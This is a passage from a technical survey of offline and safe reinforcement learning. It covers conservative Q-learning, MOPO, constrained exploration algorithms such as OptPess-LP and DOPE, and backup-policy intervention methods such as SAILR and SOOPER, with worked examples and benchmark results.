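Exact counts are as useless for camera images or joint angles as they were for the helicopter, so practical methods estimate values with neural networks and need another way to be pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change what the network learns. Let Q(s, a) be the network's estimate of the total reward after taking action a in state s. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

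α · ( E_{a∼μ}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼data}[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E_{data}[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ].

The standard squared term pulls the estimate towards the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The new term lowers the values of actions drawn from μ, which concentrates on actions that currently have high estimated values, and raises the values of actions in the data. The weight α sets how strong this effect is.

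If a table stores each value separately, one update gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( μ(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1 ),

where π_b is the policy that collected the data. Suppose α = 1, and the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while μ chooses each of them half of the time. CQL then raises A by about 0.44 and lowers B by 4. The average under μ falls by about 1.8. CQL can therefore overrate a single common action, but with a large enough α its estimate of the whole policy's value is a lower bound. For an action that never appears in the data, nothing holds the value up.

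The penalty depends on an action's share of the data, not on the number of samples. For a fixed α, an action that appears 10 times in 100 gets the same penalty as one that appears 100,000 times in a million. Kumar and colleagues prove that the α needed for a lower bound shrinks as the dataset grows. Their proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

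In the CQL experiments, the lower bound held on all three datasets tested. On recordings of a simulated hopping robot, CQL's estimate was about 7 points below the true value. A common safeguard at the time was to take the lowest estimate from several networks. On the same data, the lowest of 20 estimates was still about 885,000 too high.

### MOPO and penalties on a learned model

CQL never learns how the environment works. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and then train a policy on simulated experience from these networks. A policy trained in this way tends to exploit the networks' mistakes, so MOPO replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

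r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the policy's value in the penalised model is a lower bound on its true value. The resulting guarantee has the same form as the bound above: MOPO does at least as well as any other policy, minus 2λ times the total model error that the other policy would encounter.

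The theoretical value of λ can be very large. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99, so a model error of 1% would cancel almost the whole reward for a step. In practice, the user chooses λ, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate of the error has no theoretical guarantee.

A model lets the policy depart from the recorded behaviour where the model seems reliable. In one test, the data showed a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. Under the new reward, MOPO scored about 4,017, the same algorithm without the penalty scored 2,971, and the best recorded episode scored 1,809. The 2025 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* adapts MOPO's penalty for use with real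 robots.

### Benchmark results in 2020 and now

The standard benchmark, D4RL, consists of fixed datasets for simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. In 2020, CQL's largest gains over earlier methods were on mixed data. On a combination of random and expert recordings of a walking robot, it scored 91, while the best earlier method scored under 3. On data from a single policy, it did roughly as well as earlier methods. MOPO did well on varied data, but on one dataset for a hopping robot it scored only 24, while plain imitation scored 112. In theory, MOPO should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, so its error estimate was evidently not good enough on that dataset.

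Both methods now serve as baselines and no longer have the best results. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares them with newer methods on a later version of the datasets. VIPO, a pessimistic method that learns a model, has the highest average score. NEUBAY, the paper's own method, uses no penalty.

| Method | Average over 12 datasets | Walking robot, random data | Hopping robot, data from one mediocre policy |
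|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 61.6 | 5.4 | 61.9 |
| MOPO | 70.3 | 7.4 | 62.8 |
| VIPO | 83.6 | 20.0 | 107.7 |
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 34.1 | 54.2 |

Pessimism remains the usual approach, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) calls conservatism the dominant design principle of the field. MOPO still often fails to match an expert even when the dataset contains expert behaviour, according to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (November 2026).

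These scores are weak evidence of safety in real use. As Ni and colleagues point out, researchers commonly choose settings such as the penalty size λ by running the finished policies in the true environment and keeping the best. A hospital cannot test several treatment policies on patients to choose λ.

### Pessimism about reward and pessimism about cost

All of these methods are pessimistic about reward and assume that an uncertain action earns little. Algorithms that explore under a cost limit are pessimistic about cost. They assume that an uncertain action does the most harm consistent with the data, and they keep that estimate within the safety budget. The two kinds of pessimism can lead to very different behaviour, even with the same data.

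Suppose the parcel robot has crossed the landing 100 times without falling. If the true risk were 2% per crossing, this would happen about 13% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only risks above about 3%. A learner that is pessimistic about reward assumes a 3% risk and still estimates that crossing on every trip is worth about 85 points a day, compared with 60 for the corridor. It therefore crosses ten times a day, even though the assumed risk implies a fall on 26% of days. A learner that is pessimistic about cost, with a limit of 0.05 expected falls per day, allows one crossing a day, because a second would raise expected falls to about 0.06.

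Pessimism about reward is enough if the reward penalizes harm heavily. Suppose the robot also loses 500 points when it falls. At an assumed risk of 3%, it would lose an average of 15 points per crossing through falls and gain less than 4 compared with taking the corridor, so it stays in the corridor. A learner without pessimism would keep crossing, because it has never seen a fall and estimates the risk as zero.

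Pessimism about reward, like SPIBB, does not protect against harms that the reward omits. Yu and colleagues list the difficulty of designing a suitable reward as one of their method's remaining risks.

Protection also fails when the uncertainty estimate is too small. Statistical methods can derive a valid penalty from counts, but with neural networks the penalty usually depends on how much noise the networks predict or how far they disagree. Several networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. The policy then favors the states and actions where this happens, because they combine a high value estimate with a low penalty.

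Pessimism protects well against unfamiliar actions, but much less well against familiar actions with rare bad outcomes. The hardest case is a danger that never appears in the data. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, a record of 100 uses will contain no accident about 90% of the time. A penalty based on counts allows for an accident, although someone has to specify how bad it would be. A learned model may not allow for one at all. If no recording shows a robot falling, every network in an ensemble may confidently predict that the robot will stay upright.

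### The price of pessimism

A pessimistic learner leaves good actions untried if the data contain too little about them. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half of the time. With a large enough penalty, the learner always plays the first machine and wins about 50 times, even if the second would pay out 90 times.

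One reply is that an offline learner cannot do better without taking a risk, because the data are equally compatible with a second machine that never pays. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that some loss is unavoidable when the data cover the best policy poorly. This justifies some, but not all, of the pessimism in current algorithms.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a separate penalty at every step is more cautious than necessary. Suppose the data leave open whether the wind blows from the east or the west. A drone flying east and then back would face a headwind on only one leg, but a penalty at each step lowers its estimated value as if it faced one on both. Their method instead considers complete value functions that fit the data. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these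 functions gives it at the start of the episode, then chooses the policy with the highest score. In linear MDPs with few actions, this reduces the data required by a factor proportional to the number of features. However, the exact algorithm is too slow to run, and the practical version has a somewhat weaker guarantee.

Other methods use less pessimism and let the agent correct its estimates later. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL, lowers the value of an unfamiliar action only if that value exceeds the value of the recorded behaviour. *Offline-to-online Reinforcement Learning for Image-based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations* (2024) builds on CQL in this way for a robot that learns first from recordings and then by practising.

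Ni and colleagues drop the penalty. NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment, whose predictions agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, and searches for a policy that does well on average across them. The policy chooses actions based on what has happened so far in the episode, so it can test an unfamiliar action and choose differently if the result is bad. In the slot machine example, it tries the second machine briefly and then keeps to the better one, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

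The benchmark results support both sides. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 datasets with mediocre but reasonably varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. Adding a penalty raised its score on the hopping robot in the table from 54 to 106, but a heavy penalty lowered its average over the 12 datasets from 80 to 57.

This approach is hard to use safely mainly because the agent tests unfamiliar actions in the real environment. A bad round on a slot machine means missing at most one win, and the agent can switch back, but on a staircase the test itself could cause a fall that a pessimistic policy would have avoided.

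## Choosing cautious policies between episodes

A learner that acts in the environment can collect the data that an offline learner lacks, but it may cause harm. In one family of algorithms, the learner chooses a policy before each episode, follows it to the end and then updates its estimates. To limit harm, every policy must satisfy the constraint J_c(π) ≤ d, although the learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities.

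### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A learner that updates its policy between episodes would get stuck if it were pessimistic about both reward and cost, because untried actions would look both unprofitable and dangerous. Safe exploration algorithms therefore overestimate both. Overestimating cost means that a policy that seems to meet the cost limit does meet it. Overestimating reward makes the learner prefer, among the policies that seem to meet the limit, those that reach unfamiliar states and try unfamiliar actions. If an unfamiliar action turns out badly, the learner loses some reward but gains data, and the overestimate shrinks.

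Earlier algorithms also used optimistic estimates of cost. Their guarantees allowed total constraint violation to grow with √K over K episodes, so violations could continue for as long as the learner ran. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed that a learner can avoid violations altogether if it starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost, c_b, is strictly below the limit.

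### OptPess-LP step by step

Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following before each episode of H steps:

1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes.
2. Work out how wrong each estimate could be, given the number of samples. This gives a confidence set, a range of values that very probably contains the truth.
3. Raise every cost estimate and every reward estimate by an amount that depends on this uncertainty.
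4. Calculate the baseline's expected cost from the raised estimates. If it is at least halfway between c_b and d, play the baseline.
5. Otherwise, find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d, and play it.

The cost used in steps 4 and 5 is

ĉ(s, a) + (1 + H|S|) · √(Z / n(s, a)), with Z = log(16|S|²|A|HK / δ),

where ĉ is the average recorded cost and n is the number of samples. This is the same kind of count-based penalty that offline methods subtract from value. The 1 covers errors in the recorded cost. The term H|S| covers errors in the transition probabilities, since each of up to |S| next states may be more or less likely than estimated, and each such error can affect the cost of up to H steps.

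Step 5 is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities. The parcel robot has two states (upright and fallen), two actions and ten trips, so there are 40 unknowns.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates stay within their error ranges in all K episodes. When they do, a policy's raised cost is never below its true expected cost, so every policy the learner plays meets the limit. The baseline meets the limit by assumption, even while its raised cost is above it.

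Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

(H³ / (d − c_b)) · √(|S|³|A|K),

plus a term that hardly depends on K. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero.

### Why the baseline's margin matters

The gap between the baseline's cost and the limit appears in the bound because the best policy may fail the cautious test. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs 4 and a promising new policy has a pessimistic cost of 12. The learner can't adopt the new policy outright, but at the start of each episode it could choose the new policy with probability 0.75 and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost would then be at most 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10.

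The proof uses the mixture, but OptPess-LP doesn't choose between policies at random. For any such mixture, some policy that randomises individual actions has the same expected reward and cost, and the linear programme searches over all policies of this type.

If the new policy is the best one, the mixture keeps 75% of that policy's advantage over the baseline. If the baseline cost 9, the learner could play the new policy only a third of the time and would keep a third of the advantage. OptPess-LP compensates by raising its reward estimates further when the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit is small, which leads to more exploration and a weaker guarantee. Raising the baseline's cost from 4 to 9 makes the main term of the regret bound six times as large.

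These methods constrain expected cost, so a single episode may still exceed the limit. In three episodes out of four, the learner in the example follows a policy whose expected cost may be as high as 12. The confidence level 1 − δ is the probability that every chosen policy has an acceptable expected cost, not the probability that every episode stays within the limit. Stopping an episode that is going wrong requires a backup policy that can take over partway through.

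### How long the baseline stays in charge

The number of episodes in which OptPess-LP plays the baseline has an upper bound that hardly depends on K, but the bound can be very large. For example, suppose the parcel robot has a limit of 0.05 and its baseline is the corridor, which has a cost of 0. After n days in the corridor, the penalties add up to 10 × 21 × √(Z/n). For a run of three billion days at 95% confidence, Z is about 32, and the total takes about 2.3 billion days to fall below 0.025, halfway between the baseline's cost and the limit.

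Even then, the robot departs very little from the baseline at first. It has never crossed the landing, so the formula gives one crossing a pessimistic cost of about 119, although a fall has a cost of only 1. With 0.025 to spare, the robot can try crossing on about one day in 4,800. Each attempt lowers the estimate and lets the robot cross a little more often.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in simulations of OptPess-LP. The algorithm's cost estimates were so pessimistic that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches, and its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

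Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), keeps the raised costs and rewards but adds a second kind of optimism. OptPess-LP evaluates policies with a single estimate of the transition probabilities, whereas DOPE chooses a policy and a set of transition probabilities together, and may pick the most favourable probabilities that the data allow. This could make a dangerous policy look safe, but they prove that DOPE's penalty on cost is large enough to cover the difference between the favourable model and the true environment.

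DOPE plays the baseline for a number of episodes fixed in advance and then switches to its own policies. Its regret bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √|S| but still has the gap d − c_b in the denominator.

One test simulated media streaming over a wireless link. At each of ten steps, the learner chose a fast service, which delivered a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which did so with probability 0.1. The aim was to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The baseline used the fast service once per episode on average. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint. DOPE's regret levelled off after an initial phase, while OptPess-LP's was still rising steadily at the end. An algorithm that was optimistic about cost learned fastest but violated the constraint significantly.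 Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

Bura and colleagues credit the second kind of optimism for the improvement. The experiments cannot confirm this, because each algorithm ran with its own error ranges, and DOPE's are much narrower for nearly certain transitions. With DOPE's penalties, the corridor's pessimistic cost would fall below 0.025 after about 12 million days instead of 2.3 billion, but even 12 million days is far too long for a real robot.

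### Learning without a baseline to follow

Liu and colleagues developed a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for cases where nobody can supply a safe policy but there is reason to believe that one exists. It requires a number c_b below the limit and the assurance that some policy has that expected cost, but not the policy itself.

The algorithm puts a price on cost and, before each episode, chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward minus the price times the estimated cost. After choosing, it adjusts the price:

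new price = max(0, old price + estimated cost + ε_k − d).

The penalty weight on cost rises when the estimated cost plus a safety margin ε_k exceeds the limit, and falls when the sum is below it. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the episode number. All the pessimism comes from this margin, since the cost estimates are optimistic. Computing each policy takes only an ordinary planning calculation, which is faster than solving a linear programme.

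The weight on cost starts at zero, so the learner ignores cost in the first episode. It may keep violating the constraint until the weight has risen far enough. Total violation is guaranteed to stay below a constant, however many episodes follow. The algorithm's regret bound has the same main term as that of OptPess-LP.

The definition of total violation here is lenient, because episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. With a limit of 10, a hundred policies with an expected cost of 12 followed by two hundred with an expected cost of 9 count as no violation. This makes sense for an energy budget, where savings in one week can offset overspending in another, but little sense for injuries. Bura and colleagues use a stricter measure in their experiments, which adds up the excess over the limit and gives no credit for episodes below it.

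### Too many states to count

OptPess-LP and DOPE keep a separate count for every state and action, and their linear programmes grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to linear constrained MDPs with m known features. The number of states can then be very large, because the learner only has to estimate the effects of the features.

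It is hard to guarantee that at least one policy passes the cautious test. Earlier research solved this for one-step problems by giving the learner a single action known in advance to be safe. Each action in these problems is a vector of features, and its expected cost is a linear function of that vector. Because the learner knows the one action is safe, it can drop the uncertainty penalty along that action's direction. The policy of always taking the safe action then passes from the first round, and the learner can immediately start mixing in other actions.

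Over a whole episode, the limit applies to a policy rather than an action. The policies in these algorithms are nonlinear functions of estimated values, so no single vector represents the safe policy, and there is no direction from which to remove the penalty.

Kitamura and colleagues instead use the baseline only while the learner's estimate of the baseline's cost is too uncertain. Each baseline episode adds data about that cost, so the number of these episodes grows only logarithmically with K.

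The OPSE-LCMDP algorithm replaces the linear programme with a search over a single weight, λ. It scores each action by adding its optimistic reward to λ times a pessimistic measure of safety, and picks actions with higher scores more often. A larger λ puts more weight on safety. If the policy with λ = 0 already passes the cautious test, the learner plays it. If even the largest permitted λ fails, the learner plays the baseline. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the range of λ to find a value just large enough to pass.

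The main term of the regret bound is (H⁴ / (d − c_b)) · √(m⁵K), which does not depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for linear constrained MDPs needed computing time on the order of K^H, or 10²⁰ for 100 episodes of ten steps, and still allowed violations. In simulations, OPSE-LCMDP violated no constraints, while the earlier algorithm did. OPSE-LCMDP handles only one constraint and assumes that every episode starts in the same state. Extending it to several constraints is hard because its search relies on λ being a single number, and λ would become a list.

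### Sampled models for continuous systems

Many robots have neither a countable set of states nor linear dynamics. A learner could still require a policy to be safe in the worst model that fits the data, but finding that model is usually intractable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks safety in a finite number of models instead.

SBSRL models the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every state and action. It samples M possible versions of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost under every version is at most the limit d minus a margin. As data come in, the method trims the samples to fit the data. If M is large enough, at least one sample is very probably close to the true dynamics, and the margin covers the remaining difference.

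SBSRL also explores differently from OptPess-LP and DOPE, which reward the learner for visiting unfamiliar states. Such bonuses need careful tuning in practice. SBSRL instead maximises reward under its average model, but requires each policy to encounter enough model uncertainty. If the safe policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, SBSRL chooses it. Learning ends when no safe policy meets the requirement. The final policy is then close to the best one that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. A better policy may exist, but the learner will not find it if it can only be reached through unsafe ones.

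On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and met the limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model violated the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, a method that only explores in its first three or five episodes.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car started with a policy trained on recorded drives. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on that policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit, while a version that used an average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

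These results do not test the guarantee. The theory can require very many samples, with the number growing exponentially with the number of state variables, but the simulations used 30. Each sample would need about a 10% chance of being a close match for 30 samples to include one with 95% confidence. The main simulations also used a faster sampling procedure that the proof doesn't cover, and the car used five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process.

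### What each algorithm must be given

All five algorithms need the limit d and a confidence level. Beyond that, they differ in what someone has to supply:

| Algorithm | Needed before the first episode | Expected cost within the limit in every episode? |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A baseline policy and its expected cost | Yes, with high probability |
| DOPE | A baseline policy and its expected cost | Yes, with high probability |
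| OptPess-PrimalDual | A cost below the limit that some unknown policy achieves | No, early episodes may exceed it |
| OPSE-LCMDP | A baseline policy, its margin below the limit, and suitable features | Yes, with high probability |
| SBSRL | A model of the system and a bound on its error, tight enough that some policy is safe in every model within the bound | Yes, with high probability, for the Gaussian process version |

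The baseline's exact cost is the easiest of these to do without. OptPess-LP also works with an upper bound on that cost, provided the bound is below the limit. If no such bound is known, the learner can estimate one by running the baseline for a while, which is safe because the baseline is safe. The baseline's cost must still be strictly below the limit, because a baseline that uses the whole safety budget leaves no room for exploration.

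SBSRL can use its initial model to search for a safe policy, so it doesn't need an existing baseline, but it does need a reliable bound on that model's error. If the bound is too small, the true system may differ from every sample, and a policy that passes all the checks may still be unsafe. Vignola and colleagues calibrated the race car's model with recorded drives, so somebody had to drive the car acceptably before the algorithm could take over. Somebody also had to return the car to the start after each episode.

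## Handing over to a backup policy during an episode

Methods with a backup policy check each action before the learner takes it, so they can intervene during an episode, which OptPess-LP and its relatives can't do. The learner's own policy can therefore be unsafe, as long as the backup takes over in time. If it takes over too early, the learner gains little experience, and if it takes over too late, it may be unable to prevent harm.

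### SAILR: comparing an action with the backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, describe an algorithm called SAILR, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of this if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the backup from then on. (Because of discounting, later harm counts slightly less.) Let Q(s, μ) be the estimate if the backup, μ, takes over immediately. SAILR calculates the difference,

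A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ),

and lets the backup act if A(s, a) is above a threshold η. Suppose the backup has a 1% risk from the current state, the learner's action would raise the risk to 4%, and η is 0.02. The difference is 0.03, so the backup acts.

If the backup would crash 90% of the time and the learner's action would lower the risk to 85%, SAILR lets the learner act. A simpler rule that blocks every action with a risk above, say, 5% works badly in states like this, where the backup is of little use, because it hands control to the more dangerous policy.

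The learner trains on a modified MDP in which every blocked action ends the episode with a reward of −1. In the real environment, the backup acts when an action is blocked, but the learner's training data for that episode end with the blocked action. Since the modified MDP has no separate constraint, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. A policy that does well in it rarely proposes blocked actions, so it should remain safe without the backup after training.

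For this to work, every state with a blocked action also needs an allowed one. Otherwise, the learner might head for a state where SAILR blocks every action, because the rewards collected on the way outweigh the final −1. The test on A(s, a) always allows at least one action, because the least risky action in a state cannot be riskier than the backup policy.

In one experiment, a simulated cheetah robot had to run while keeping part of its body within a height range. One version used a different test, in which the backup took over if the predicted height after the next action was too close to the edge of the range. This prevented every violation during training, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the height test sometimes left no allowed action. Versions that estimated risk by planning several steps ahead produced consistently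 safe policies. All the SAILR versions had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the standard constrained algorithms.

### What SAILR guarantees

SAILR assumes that someone has listed the unsafe states, that the agent can never leave them once it enters, and that they give no reward. The parcel robot fits these assumptions because it does no more work that day after a fall. A car that can clip a cone and keep driving doesn't fit them unless the episode ends at the first collision.

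The backup has to be safe from the starting states, but it need not be safe everywhere or earn any reward. If Q(s, a) is always at least the discounted average of the backup's estimated risk one step later, the risk during training is at most

Q(start, μ) + η / (1 − γ).

With η = 0, the learner may not take any action that raises the backup's risk, so the total risk cannot exceed the backup's risk at the start. After training, the bound increases by ε, the amount by which the final policy falls short of the best policy in the modified MDP.

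The threshold η applies to each step, so small values add up. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the added risk below 5%, η would have to be below 0.0005.

The parcel robot illustrates the drawback of testing each step separately. With the corridor as its backup, each crossing of the landing adds a 0.02 risk of falling. If η is below 0.02, the robot never crosses. If η is 0.02 or more, it crosses on all ten trips and falls on 18% of days. A budget of 0.05 falls per day would allow two crossings, but no fixed threshold makes the robot cross twice and then stop.

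Interventions can also reduce the final policy's reward, which may fall short of the best safe policy's by up to 2P / (1 − γ) + ε, where P is roughly the probability that the best safe policy would trigger an intervention. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a P of 10% allows a loss of 20 out of a maximum possible return of 100. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's theory gives no conditions under which P shrinks as the agent learns.

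### SOOPER: a running total of cost

Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, keeps track of cost over the whole episode. It learns a model of the environment that predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty, σ_n(s, a), for each prediction in episode n. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The backup takes over if

c_t + γ^t · Q_n(s_t, a_t) ≥ d,

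where c_t is the discounted cost that the agent has already incurred and d is the safety budget. Q_n is the estimated further cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup.

SOOPER simulates the backup policy in its average model and adds a penalty of λ times the uncertainty to the cost of every step, instead of searching for the worst model that fits the data. If λ is large enough, the estimated cost is at least as high as the worst-case cost. MOPO subtracts a similar penalty from reward.

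For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, the predicted further cost is 3, and the uncertainty penalty adds 2. Ignoring discounting, the total is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, which is over budget, so the backup takes over for the rest of the episode. Without the penalty, the total would have been 9 and the learner would have stayed in control. If more data later reduce the penalty to 0.5, the total in the same situation is 9.5, and SOOPER allows the action.

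The backup should still be able to finish within the budget because the learner's previous action passed the same test, which included the cost of handing over on the next step.

### Learning to do better than the backup

SOOPER trains the learner's policy on episodes simulated with the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the learner proposes an action that would trigger the handover. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's return from that state.

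Suppose the backup would earn 20 from the current state. A shortcut that triggers the handover is then worth 20 to the learner, however much the shortcut itself might have earned. If a slower route stays within the budget and earns 30, the learner chooses it. With SOOPER's final reward, the learner avoids handovers only when it can do better without them. SAILR's fixed −1 would also discourage the shortcut, but it doesn't depend on how well the backup performs.

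In tests on a pole-balancing task and a simulated race car, the agent used the backup less and less as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues let simulated episodes continue past the handover point, costs remained high, because the agent got no signal during training that it was triggering the backup.

Like OptPess-LP and DOPE, SOOPER rewards the learner for visiting unfamiliar states, in this case by adding a bonus for uncertainty in the simulated episodes. The data from these visits lower the uncertainty penalty on cost, so more actions pass the handover test. Some earlier methods have a separate exploration phase that ignores reward, during which the agent may perform very badly.

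Vignola and colleagues, who include several of SOOPER's authors, argue that SOOPER's uncertainty penalties can make a learner too cautious and that exploration bonuses are hard to tune. The SOOPER experiments support the second criticism. On the pole-balancing task, regret was lowest at an intermediate bonus, because the agent explored too little with a small bonus and too much with a large one.

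### The safety theorem and a gap in it

According to SOOPER's safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode. The argument works if each action always has the same result. It appears to have a gap when results are random, because the test counts costs that occurred and ignores risks that happened not to cause harm.

Suppose the budget is again 10, and an action is equally likely to lead to a state where handing over would bring the total cost to 12 or to one where it would bring the total to 7. The average is 9.5, so the action passes. In the first state, the backup takes over and the total is 12. In the second, the learner stays in control and may take further actions that bring the total to just under 10. The average is then close to 11, which is over the budget. The published proof considers episodes in which the backup takes over and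 episodes in which it does not, but does not account for the fact that chance decides between them.

The excess can be much larger, as when the parcel robot has a budget of 0.05 falls per day and the corridor as its backup. While the robot is upright, its cost so far is 0 and one more crossing has an expected cost of 0.02. It therefore passes the test on all ten trips unless it has already fallen, and its expected number of falls is 0.18. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, which the parcel robot does not have, but the same problem can arise under those assumptions if an action has a small chance of a large cost. One remedy would be to count 0.02 against the budget for every crossing, whether or not the robot falls, so that it stops after two crossings.

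The test does provide a weaker form of safety. Whenever it lets the learner act, handing over on the next step would keep the expected total within the budget, given what has happened so far.

### The regret theorem

The second theorem concerns reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret over N episodes is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The average regret per episode shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This holds for very smooth dynamics, where Γ grows only as a power of log N.

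The proof splits the regret into loss from planning with an imperfect model and loss from handing over when the best safe policy could have continued. Both shrink as the model becomes more certain. This bound also covers reward lost during learning, whereas SAILR's guarantee concerns the final policy.

### Experiments in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with backups from several sources:

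| Test | Source of the backup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | Training in simulators with different dynamics | Within the cost limit on all five |
| Navigation around hazards | 2 million recorded transitions | Within the limit, with more reward than the other methods |
| Pole balancing from camera images | Training with different dynamics | Within the limit, with near-optimal reward |
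| Real race car | Training in a physics simulator | Within the limit, with about twice the backup's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving | Within the limit, with more reward than the backup |

In the first test, the training conditions deliberately differed from the test conditions. For example, the simulator used to train the car's backup ignored how the tyres interact with the ground. The test compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard constrained algorithms that have no safety guarantee during learning. All four methods started from the same policy. On each task, SOOPER's reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

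The real-car set-up resembled the later SBSRL test, with 60 decisions a second and a cost based on collision energy. Leaving the permitted area also had a cost. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyre obstacles, and delays in the steering, motor and motion-capture system made it harder to control. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The cost estimates in the simulations are usually averages over 128 episodes, so the results describe average cost, not the cost of each episode. They also do not establish whether the safety theorem holds, because an algorithm can stay within a limit on these tasks and still be unsafe on others.

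Another experiment showed how much SOOPER gains from a backup that can already do something useful. The agent had to find a goal half the size of the one used to train the backup. SOOPER with this backup learned faster than a version of SAILR that started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup. Both stayed within the limit. Agents that learned from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes, even with a backup to keep them safe.

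### Calibrated uncertainty and smooth dynamics

SOOPER's theory assumes that the true dynamics stay within the model's error range for every state and action, in every episode. In the example with a budget of 10, an uncertainty penalty of 0.5 instead of 2 would let the learner continue, and the backup would take over too late if the true extra cost were 2. The theory uses a statistical error range, but the experiments use the disagreement between several neural networks, which can be low even when the networks share an error.

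The value of λ that the theory requires can also be very large. For a system with four state variables, costs of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, it is about 5,900 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error range extends two standard deviations on each side. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the estimated cost of each step, so with a budget of 10, the backup policy would take over almost immediately. In practice, researchers choose λ themselves. On the pole-balancing task, higher values made the agent more reliably safe but reduced its reward.

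The theory also assumes that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast they can change. Some experiments break this assumption. The race car's collision cost jumps from zero to a positive value at the edge of an obstacle, and in the navigation task, the cost jumps to 1 when the robot enters a hazard zone. The good results on these tasks are encouraging, but the theorems do not cover such tasks.

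The theorems also assume Gaussian noise. Wendl and colleagues tested a different kind of noise by adding random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and its performance did not drop, although its backup policy had never trained with this noise.

### Episodes and resets

Each episode starts with a fresh safety budget, so a budget of 10 allows an expected total cost of 1,000 over 100 episodes. The guarantee also does not cover harm during a reset.

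After a handover, SOOPER's backup policy stays in control until the episode ends. Without resets, SOOPER would therefore stop learning from the learner's own actions after the first handover. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

The theory limits the discounted cost, whereas the experiments report the undiscounted total. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start, so in long tasks an algorithm could satisfy the theoretical limit and still cause a lot of harm late in the episode.

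### Where the backup comes from

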